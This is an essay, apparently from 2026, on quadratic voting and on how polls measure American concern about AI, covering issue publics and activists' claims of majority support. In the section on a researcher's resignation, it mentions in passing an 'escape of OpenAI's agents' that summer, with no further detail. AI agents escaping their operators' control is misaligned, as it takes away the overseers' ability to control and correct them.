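If p is the same for everyone, a voter with three times as much at stake buys three times as many votes, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that no other pricing rule guarantees this result. If v votes cost v to the power a, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to their stake, g, raised to the power 1/(a − 1). At a = 1.1, each extra vote costs nearly the same, so someone with three times the stake buys 59,049 times as many votes, and the voter with the strongest preference decides the outcome alone. At very high values of a, everyone buys about the same number of votes and the system works like majority rule. At a = 7, each of the 45 supporters would buy only 1.2 times as many votes as an opponent, and the restriction would narrowly fail.

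The argument depends on several assumptions. Voters must know what the outcome is worth to them, act independently and weigh only their own gains. They must value their unspent credits, which requires other decisions to spend them on. Society must regard the distribution of credits as fair. Everyone must believe that one more vote has the same chance of changing the result.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows in a more rigorous model that that last assumption is strictly false. When voters lean to one side on average, nearly all of them buy a tiny fraction of a vote, so one extreme opponent might find it worthwhile to outbid everybody else. But as the electorate grows, the chance that it contains such a person shrinks, and the expected loss of welfare shrinks toward zero.

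Voters in these models can save credits or spend as many as they like. In practice, organizers usually give everyone the same fixed budget for a list of issues. Casella and Sanchez show that, if an additional vote is always equally likely to matter, people should divide their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. With 100 credits, a voter who cares equally about ten issues casts about 3.2 votes on each, while one who cares only about AI casts 10 votes on it. A fixed budget measures how much people care about AI compared with the other issues on the list, so someone who cares strongly about all ten has no more influence than someone who cares mildly about all ten.

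### The 55 and the 45 under quadratic voting

In the example, each opponent loses 1 unit if the restriction passes and each supporter gains 3. If each opponent buys one vote for 1 credit and each supporter buys three votes for 9 credits, the restriction passes by 135 votes to 55. The 80-vote margin equals the group's net gain of 80 units.

Now suppose that the supporters overestimate the risk tenfold, so that the restriction will really bring them only 0.3 units each. They still buy three votes each and still win by 135 to 55, but the outcome is now harmful:

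45 × 0.3 − 55 × 1 = −41.5.

Majority rule would have rejected the restriction. The mistake could be much smaller and the restriction would still do more harm than good, as long as its supporters overestimated their gain by a factor of more than about 2.5. Having to spend 9 credits on something he values far less deters a voter who knows he is exaggerating, but not one who sincerely overestimates his gain.

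The opposite mistake is just as possible. If the danger is real and only 15 of the 100 voters see it, they cast 45 votes at three each, and the other 85 can defeat them with one vote each. Quadratic voting would then block a law that protects everyone. The number of votes people buy reflects both what is at stake and what they believe, and nobody counting the ballots can separate the two.

Collusion causes a different kind of error. Suppose the supporters would gain only 1 unit each, so the restriction should fail by 55 to 45. Four of them agree to count one another's gains as their own. Each acts as if 4 units were at stake and buys four votes, so together they cast 16 votes instead of 4, and the restriction passes by 57 to 55. Opponents can also collude. In the original example, ten colluding opponents would cast 100 votes instead of 10, and the restriction would fail by 145 to 135.

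Conspirators have a reason to cheat each other. Each of the four spends 16 credits on votes that his own gain does not justify, so he would do better to buy one vote and let the others buy the rest. With a secret ballot, they could not catch him. But activists often keep promises that selfish people would break, and many of them need no agreement. A campaigner who wants to protect all 100 voters from a harm of 3 units each may count all 300 units as her own stake. If her opponents think only of themselves, her side gets far more weight than it should under the theory.

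### Surveys

Most evidence on quadratic voting comes from surveys, where researchers have compared it with the familiar scales on which people rate how strongly they agree.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a February 2016 survey of Americans on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and equal pay. Respondents were randomly assigned to methods: 1,095 used a seven-point scale, 1,048 used quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 used both in turn. People revised their answers about five times under quadratic voting and once on the scale. Among those who used both, 13.1 percent took a strong position on at least eight of the ten issues when using the scale, compared with 7.2 percent under quadratic voting.

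Quarfoot and colleagues also asked respondents which issues they wanted to learn how to act on. People who had bought four or more votes for a policy were more likely to want this information than people who had bought three. The top of the scale could not reveal this difference. But wanting information takes little effort, and the method also had problems. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they were using up leftover credits on issues they did not care about.

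*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) reports a later, tougher test. In October 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to an ordinary scale, the same scale with an added question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups on either side of gun control or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

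Quadratic voting predicted donations better than the ordinary scale did. In the later tasks, its estimated relationship with behavior was at least twice as strong as the scale's, while the importance question improved on the scale by 50 percent at most. But the later samples were too small to show that quadratic voting beat the importance question. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, at 6 percent compared with 1 percent for the other methods. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that two people who each buy three votes may not care equally.

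Neither survey included questions about AI. They suggest that making people choose between issues helps pollsters identify who will act, but they don't show whether the method leads to better laws.

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four proposed ballot measures, on bilingual education, immigration, teacher tenure and public bonds. Respondents divided 100 points among the measures to show how much each mattered to them. About half then used a bonus vote, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones.

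Neither system changed any of the four results, although under quadratic voting the immigration measure failed by only 124.6 to 124.4. Casella and Sanchez drew random samples from their respondents and simulated 10,000 elections for each system to see what might happen in other electorates. A minority won at least one measure in about 30 percent of the simulations with quadratic voting and 35 percent with storable votes. When the simulated voters made the same choices as the real ones, quadratic voting captured about two thirds of the possible gain in average welfare that majority rule had missed, and storable votes captured about a third. These differences were not statistically significant.

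Among the simulations based on real choices in which a minority won, total welfare was lower in 36 percent under quadratic voting and 28 percent under storable votes. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent put everything into a single vote, while the theory recommended it for 24 percent.

### Colorado

The best-known political use of quadratic voting began in Colorado's House of Representatives in 2019. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills, which would have cost over $120 million, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called "this big blob" of bills with similar totals. Another weakness of ordinary voting, Rogers explained in *WIRED*, was that each of the 41 Democrats probably had a bill on the list and would vote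 for it.

The Democrats therefore tried quadratic voting, anonymously and by computer. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and Hansen was pleased with how clear the ranking was. Party leaders still decided what to fund, and they chose some bills that had ranked low. Hansen thought many of the winners would have been funded under any procedure. The state senate's Democrats used a simple ranking that year, which Senator Rachel Zenzinger found more straightforward. Nobody can tell which method chose better bills, because the two chambers voted under different conditions and no one measured the results.

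RadicalxChange, the foundation that promotes the method, reports in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* that working groups in the executive branch also used it to set priorities in 2020, and that senate Republicans joined in 2022. In 2023 Democrats used it to rank 140 bills, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023).

A conservative group sued that summer. In its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), the Denver District Court ruled that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open meetings law, because ranking bills was part of making policy and the public had a right to know how its representatives had ranked them. The judge called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, but barred the legislators from using it without full transparency. Goodland (2024) reports in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado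 lawmakers want to spend* that the Democrats had replaced it with another process by April 2024.

The ruling exposes a difficulty for legislatures. Secrecy is the main protection against vote buying and trading, since a buyer will not pay for a vote he cannot check. In an article quoted in the online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin argues that even voters themselves must be unable to prove how they voted. Citizens can have that kind of secrecy in a referendum, but legislators cannot, because their constituents need to know what they did.

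### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the rich can buy more votes. In Lalley and Weyl's formal model, people pay for votes in dollars. If a dollar matters one tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, the rich voter buys ten times as many votes even when both have the same well-being at stake. Lalley and Weyl concede in their 2018 article that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal, and they prefer artificial credits that everyone receives in fair shares. Such credits would prevent rich people from buying extra votes, but they could still pay for advertising to influence how others spend theirs.

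Artificial credits do not prevent collusion. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out that people who secretly buy or trade votes can get them at a constant price instead of a rising one. A voter with 100 credits can cast only 10 votes, but if he could give one credit to each of 100 indifferent people, they could cast 100 votes for him. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that the problem is worse than under ordinary voting, because quadratic voting lets people respond to a pact by casting extra votes.

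Weyl replies that collusion usually does little damage. Lalley and Weyl report that in his calculations, which also allow for imperfectly rational voters, quadratic voting rarely loses more than a very small share of possible welfare. But *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, which presents these calculations, relies on conjectures that mathematicians have proved only in similar settings. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that such models describe real elections at all, and expect social and psychological forces to determine most of what voters do. That seems likely for AI, where a frightening news story could change how people spend their credits without changing what they have at stake.

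Other critics object that unequal votes violate political equality. RadicalxChange answers in *Quadratic Voting* that everyone has the same fixed amount of "voice", so using a lot of it on one issue leaves less for the rest. Its president, Matt Prewitt, told The Colorado Sun that the method "imposes a cost on fanaticism". A voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue, or a total of about 32 by dividing the credits equally among ten issues.

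This is a good reply if equality means an equal opportunity to influence a whole set of decisions. It is less convincing when one decision matters much more than the others. If a voter spent her credits on housing because she had never heard of superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence then passed against her wishes, she might not feel she had been treated as an equal.

Whoever draws up the list of issues also gains power. If the list contains one AI bill, a campaigner can put 10 votes on that bill. If it contains three AI bills that he considers equally important, he can put only about 5.8 votes on each.

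### What AI campaigners would gain and give up

Suppose each voter has a fixed budget of 100 credits, and AI campaigners spend all of theirs on ten votes each for a restriction. If everyone else cast one vote against it, the campaigners would need just over one eleventh of the electorate to win. If everyone else cast two, they would need just over one sixth. They would then have no credits left to vote on health care, taxes or anything else on the list.

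The campaigners might still be too few to win. If all the signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, at most one American adult in 250, spent every credit on a ban, one adult in 25 could match them by casting a single vote against it. The campaigners would also need many people who care less about the issue to spend a credit or two on their side.

Almost no legislature or electorate uses any of these rules to make binding decisions, apart from the informal vote trading common in most legislatures. Colorado's polls were advisory, and Lalley and Weyl themselves advised against political uses without smaller trials first. AI activists therefore cannot claim extra votes for caring more. Where each person has one vote, they have to persuade other voters or put pressure on politicians, and no rule limits how much their intensity counts or makes them give up influence on other issues.

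## How much the public cares about AI, and how that is measured

Activists who want to persuade voters or put pressure on politicians need to know how many people already care about AI. Estimates from 2026 polls differ widely. In a May *Fox News Poll*, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026). When Gallup asked Americans the same month to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned advances in technology (Gallup, 2026).

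Both results can be accurate, because an issue that people feel strongly about can still have low salience.

### Converse on answers without opinions

Polls can also record opinions that people don't really hold. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in a 1964 essay, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, and they switched about as often over two years as over four. If arguments or events had been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated over time. Converse inferred that a small group had firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random.

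Suppose that a share s of the public has firm opinions and everyone else flips a coin at each interview. Half of the coin flippers will give a different answer the next time, so the share of people who switch is

(1 − s)/2.

In a hypothetical poll, a pollster asks 1,000 people in June whether training a very large AI model should require a federal license, and 600 say yes. When she asks them again in September, 400 switch their answer. If people without a firm opinion answer at random each time, about half of them will switch, so 400 switches imply that about 800 people have no firm opinion and only 200 do. Random answers then account for about 400 of the 600 yes answers in June, so the reported 60 percent support includes only about 200 firm supporters.

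This model fitted the question on power and housing well but other questions less well. Later scholars judged the public less harshly. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague survey questions, and John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A woman who hopes that AI will cure her mother and fears that it will take her job may give different answers in June and September even if she has thought about it a good deal, so a campaigner could not count on her support for a particular bill.

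### Issue publics

In the same essay, Converse suggested that most people ignore most issues but that some care deeply about one or two. He called the people with well-formed views on an issue its "issue public". A farmer, for example, may know a lot about crop subsidies but little about banking. If he was right, even a poorly informed electorate can contain many small groups that each judge politicians competently on one subject.

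Researchers had trouble testing this idea because they usually gave people a list of issues and treated everyone who rated one as very important as a member of its issue public. In a short 2023 book, the political scientists Timothy Ryan and Andrew Ehlinger proposed starting instead from the concerns people name in their own words. They concluded that issue publics exist but are smaller and more specific than earlier scholars had assumed. For example, a person may care about tariffs on soybeans rather than about "the economy".

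They also concluded that researchers had underestimated how much opinions on issues matter in elections. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 voters rate an issue as very important but only 5 of them base their vote on it. A researcher who studies all 40 will find that the issue sways one in eight and may decide that it hardly matters. But it matters more than anything else to those 5, and 5 votes in 100 can decide a close race.

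### What each kind of question captures

Asking people how strongly they agree with a statement mostly reveals which side they are on, because they can easily say "strongly agree" about everything. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, about one person in eight took a strong position on at least eight of ten issues when using an ordinary agreement scale.

Ratings of importance or urgency come closer to measuring intensity, but they usually don't make people choose between issues. People on opposite sides can also give the same rating. An investor who wants Congress to override the states' AI laws and a member of PauseAI could both tell a pollster that federal action on AI is extremely urgent. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison found in 2020 that people's own ratings of an issue's importance had little bearing on how much the issue influenced their votes.

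An open-ended question about the country's most important problem measures salience, because the pollster does not suggest any answers. But it measures intensity poorly. Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005 that the question does not separate an issue's importance from whether the issue is currently a problem. Someone who expects a catastrophe from AI in ten years may truthfully name inflation as today's most important problem.

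Forced-choice questions show which issues people rank higher, but not by how much. Suppose every voter in a town rates the importance of the cost of living 9 out of 10 and AI 8. If a poll asked for their top issue, none of them would choose AI, even though they all consider it very important. The poll would give the same result if they all rated AI 1 out of 10.

Acts that require some sacrifice, such as giving money, writing to a senator or switching one's vote, are the best safeguard against people overstating their concern. But whether people take these steps also depends on whether they have money and free time and believe the act will make a difference. Switching a vote requires a candidate to switch to, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Many of them might not know which party to reward.

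### The polls of 2026

Besides Fox News and Gallup, other organizations asked about AI as an election issue. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in contested House districts to pick one top priority for Congress. In October, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked people which issues mattered most in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results, and Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports answers from the same poll about what Congress should do next.

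| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked | Result for AI | Result for another issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, May 1–17 | 1,001 adults, ±4 points | Most important problem facing the country, in one's own words | Under 0.5% (all technology) | Cost of living, 15% |
| Navigator Research, May 5–14 | 1,500 likely voters in contested districts | Most important issue for Congress, one choice from a list | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
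| Fox News, May 15–18 | 1,002 registered voters, ±3 points | How urgent it is for the government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely, 37% very | Not applicable |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults, ±3.9 points | Whether an issue is among the most important in one's vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Registered voters in the same sample | Whether it should be among Congress's highest priorities | About 40% (new AI laws) | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% |
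| Gallup, October 1–19 | Registered voters | How important an issue is to one's vote for Congress | 30% extremely (data center construction) | Iran, 47% |

The 35 percent for AI in October probably refers to the 925 registered voters in the sample rather than all 1,119 adults. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) reports it alongside 85 percent for the economy, but gives 83 percent for the economy among all adults. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with other issues.

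Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People may name more than one, so the answers add up to well over 100 percent. In Gallup's monthly results from November 2025 through July 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" was at 1 percent in December and April and at less than half a percent in every other month. The July figure was about 3 people out of 1,200.

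These figures may miss some worries about AI, because Gallup's list of categories has no entry for it. Gallup might count someone who says chatbots will take his job under unemployment, which 1 percent named in July. Other answers about AI may fall under "other non-economic" problems, at 4 percent. Even if every answer in those two categories were about AI, the total would be about 5 percent, compared with 28 percent who named the government or poor leadership.

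Gallup's October question about the midterms covered data centers, which are only one part of the dispute over AI. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the leading issues were the economy, health care and the Iran war, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. This difference is one reason to be careful with ratings, since some groups may use the top of the scale more freely, perhaps because they are more alarmed about politics in general.

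Fox News found a similar gap between age groups. Among voters aged 65 and over, 84 percent considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 69 percent of those under 30.

### Why the same public looks both intense and indifferent

The three May polls took place within three weeks of each other, so events can hardly explain why one found 77 percent and the others found 1 percent or less. Gallup interviewed adults, Fox News registered voters and Navigator likely voters in contested districts, but these differences are much too small to explain the gap.

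Most of the gap comes from whether respondents had to choose between issues. They did not have to in the October AP-NORC poll, where 85 percent counted the economy among their most important issues, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the Iran war and 35 percent AI. These figures add up to 337 percent, so the average respondent counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. In Navigator's survey, respondents who chose AI had to pass over corruption, the national debt and everything else.

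Prompting also affects measured concern, because a question about AI regulation reminds people that AI exists and that the government could do something about it. Most people also know that a new technology probably needs some rules, and they can call this urgent without having thought about what the rules should say. EconoTimes reported that 91 percent of respondents considered AI guardrails important in a late-September Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults. Any particular guardrail would be unlikely to get that much support.

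Polling on the Iran war shows a similar pattern, so AI is not a special case. In July, 3 percent of Gallup's respondents named war in the Middle East as the most important problem, and another 2 percent named war in general. In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that the Iran war was among the most important issues in their vote. Events between the two polls may account for part of the difference, but it would be wrong to infer from the July result that Americans didn't care about the war.

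AI still ranks low when pollsters ask about it the same way they ask about other issues. It trails the economy by 50 points when people can choose as many issues as they like, and very few choose it when they can pick only one. The 77 percent from Fox News is therefore good evidence that voters would welcome some government action, but not that they would punish a politician for failing to act.

Congressional staff seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, Punchbowl News' survey of senior Capitol Hill staff, found in April that only 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. If staff tell legislators that few voters care about AI, legislators have less reason to spend time on it, whatever polls on regulation show.

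### The Coxon resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risks, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk had surged.

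More attention does not necessarily mean more concern. To show that the resignation made people more worried, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after it, and no such pair of polls seems to have been published. On October 8, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view. Without a comparable figure from August, this could reflect Coxon's warning or an opinion people already held.

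Some kinds of concern had been growing for longer. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published on September 15, reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen 7 points in a year, to 27 percent. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), published the next day, reported that concern about AI's effects on the environment had also grown over the year. Even if polls had shown more worry in October than in August, part of the increase might have come from these trends, or from the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer.

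A modest effect would also be hard to detect. Two polls that each have a margin of error of 3.9 points can reliably distinguish only changes larger than about

√(3.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.5 points.

If the resignation had raised the share of voters who considered AI one of their most important issues from 31 to 35 percent, two polls of this size could easily have missed the increase, even though millions of people would have changed their minds.

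It is clearer that AI did not become a leading issue in the election. In early October, the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left at most about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration, the Iran war and AI.

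Public attention to an issue can fade within months. In Gallup's monthly polls, the share of Americans who named war in the Middle East as the most important problem rose from less than half a percent in February to 8 percent in April, then fell to 3 percent by July. Coxon's resignation was much smaller news than a war. It probably drew a good deal of attention to AI for some weeks, but it is not known whether it left more people worried than before.

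### How large is the AI issue public?

None of these polls directly measures how many people have firm, informed and lasting views on AI, but they give some idea of the number. The low estimate is the 1 percent who chose AI in Navigator's survey, or about 15 of its 1,500 respondents. With rounding and sampling error, the true share could be from a few tenths of a percent to about 2 percent. Some of those 15 may have picked AI on a whim. But the question also left out people who know and care a great deal about AI but care more about another issue, so the issue public is probably larger than 1 percent.

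At the high end is the 35 percent who counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. This is surely too high, since it includes people who counted nearly everything as important. Let f be the fraction of them who have firm, informed and lasting views. The issue public is then about

35% × f.

If f is 5 percent, the result is just under 2 percent of voters. At 10 percent it is 3.5 percent, and at 25 percent it is almost 9 percent. Because f is a guess, the uncertainty about it matters far more than sampling error in the 35 percent. Converse's findings suggest that f is low for technical policies, and Ryan and Ehlinger's suggest that counting everyone who calls an issue important greatly overstates the size of its public. A reasonable estimate is 3 or 4 percent of voters, with anything from 1 to 10 percent possible. Applied to all American adults, that range would be roughly 3 million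 to 27 million people.

A better estimate would require a survey that asks people to say in their own words what they care about, tests what they know about it, and interviews the same people again some months later. The issue public would be those who named AI both times, knew something about it and had not changed sides. They might be only 3% of the public, and even 5,000 interviews would then find only about 150 of them, so the survey would need a large sample.

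Not everyone in this issue public wants AI restrictions. It also includes engineers, investors and enthusiasts who follow the subject closely and think regulation would be a disaster. If Ryan and Ehlinger are right about how specific people's concerns are, there may be several issue publics with little in common. Residents fighting a data center may know a lot about water use and electricity prices and have no opinion on superintelligence. The Quinnipiac poll found that 72 percent of adults opposed building an AI data center in their community. According to EconoTimes, Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks the point at which AI needs to gain public support is when a building arrives in a particular place.

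Campaigners against superintelligence can therefore count on only part of a small group. If the issue public is 3.5 percent of adults and a quarter of it cares mainly about superintelligence, that quarter is a little under 1 percent of adults, or more than 2 million people. That would be far too few to win a referendum alone, but more than 2,000 times the number who attended PauseAI's London rally in November.

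## Whether AI safety activists speak for a majority that has not mobilized

Few people campaign against superintelligence, but PauseAI US and other groups say that most people already agree with them. The Future of Life Institute reports "overwhelming support" for slow, heavily regulated development of AI, and says that 64 percent of American adults want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Groups with wider interests use similar language. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, headed a list of polls "Americans Are Demanding Stronger AI Regulation." Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) accuses Senator Ted Cruz and the big technology companies of not listening to Americans.

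For activists to speak for a latent majority on AI, four things have to be true:

- Most people want AI slowed or restricted.
- They want roughly the restrictions that the activists want.
- They would still want them after hearing what they cost.
- They accept the activists as their spokespeople.

Polls give good evidence that most Americans want AI to slow down. The evidence for the rest is much weaker.

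### Polls on the pace of AI

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, so sampling error does not explain the national majority. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans, which makes the Republican majority less certain.

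Other pollsters got nearly the same answer earlier in the year. In January, Fox News (2026) found that about 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In polls for The Economist, YouGov found 65 percent around the start of June (YouGov, 2026) and 63 percent in late July (YouGov, 2026). The majority therefore seems to have existed well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

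None of these sponsors has an obvious stake in restricting AI. Fox News has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run its surveys together. The Associated Press and NORC paid for their own September 2025 poll, according to AP-NORC (2025), and presumably for this one too.

But people who think AI is moving too fast may want different things done about it. A parent might want schools to wait a few years before putting chatbots in classrooms, but not object to OpenAI training a larger model.

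### Support for regulation and support for a ban

Polls about regulation in general also find large majorities. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74 percent of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent think the government has done too little.

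The best result for the activists comes from a poll on the Sanders bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably took place before then. Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm, and Common Dreams does not say who paid for the survey.

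Groups that want AI restricted also sponsor other polls on a pause or a ban. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 percent comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted that autumn. The AI Policy Institute, another frequent source of polls, describes its work in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) as educating people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organization that does advocacy. The results may well be accurate, but the sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers go in the headline.

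Poll results on AI depend heavily on which answers people can choose. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor reports that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly 4 in 10 thought AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, and the Bentley-Gallup surveys have usually included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

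For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies at a time. Mandatory standards would require companies to take safety and security measures with their most advanced models. A ban would make it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity.

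| Choice, June 2026 | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Mandatory standards defeat both alternatives head to head, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. A ban also wins easily against no regulation. But at most 21 percent of all respondents can have chosen it both times, so at least

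63 − 21 = 42 percent

chose a ban over no regulation without choosing it over standards. They make up at least two thirds of the ban's supporters in the last row.

Much of the 68 percent support for the Sanders bill may be due to the choice respondents were given. They could support the bill or oppose it, and someone who would have preferred mandatory testing may have supported it because opposing it seemed to mean leaving AI alone.

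Activists can reply that Congress may never offer anything in between. If the real choice is between a ban and the present shortage of federal rules, the relevant result is 63 to 17. They can also object to how the institute described the standards. Under the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), companies would have to build in guardrails that keep AI "from evading human control". Many activists want a ban because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. The question assumes that the guardrails would work, and some voters who chose standards might choose a ban if they doubted that.

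In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's position. Since 66 percent preferred standards to a ban, at least 48 percent of respondents must have held both views. Perhaps they thought that meeting good standards would demonstrate control. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Another statement, which 84 percent agreed with, began with the claim that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI.

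CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

Many voters also doubt the institutions that would enforce a ban. In Fox News' January poll, 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. The Sanders bill would give the job to a new federal department.

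### Support after people hear the costs

The AI Policy Institute says its central questions included the counterargument, but the three choices in the table contain no argument against standards or a ban. Respondents heard nothing about delayed medicines, higher prices or competition with China.

Some other polls do mention a downside to slower development. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while the other 23 percent wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. Both margins are large, but "careful" and "get it right" are attractive phrases, and neither question described what a delay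 might mean for a particular person, such as a patient waiting for a drug.

Questions that name only the two goals are even less informative, because hardly anyone is against safety. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80 to 19 percent. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a set of September poll results with no named sponsor, 76 percent put safety first and 12 percent innovation.

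Support is lower when the drawback is more explicit. Demand Progress found that 79 percent of voters wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two proposals differ, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point gap.

International cooperation is a harder test, since a ban on superintelligence in one country would not stop the others. The Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against developing it anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In the May Fox News poll, only 51 percent of voters wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49 percent, including 6 in 10 Republicans, wanted the United States to act independently. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, not a ban,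 and told respondents that, according to opponents, China would carry on without restrictions. Even so, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent against.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of how opinion holds up against argument. The 1,202 adults surveyed considered a proposal to require tests of any new AI program that would make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. A program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read and rated five arguments for the proposal and five against before giving their own view. Between 59 and 69 percent found each opposing argument at least somewhat convincing, including the claims that testing would slow innovation and give federal bureaucrats too much power. For the supporting arguments, the range was 77 to 84 percent.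 After rating the arguments, 79 percent of respondents favored the proposal, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.

This is strong evidence that support for mandatory testing can survive criticism. It would be stronger if a comparison group had answered without reading the arguments, because the final figure doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The proposal also concerned ordinary decisions about loans and jobs, and a company could comply with it while building superintelligence.

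The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, reads balanced materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. Meta and Stanford University held one in four countries in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, but no deliberative poll seems to have asked people about a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

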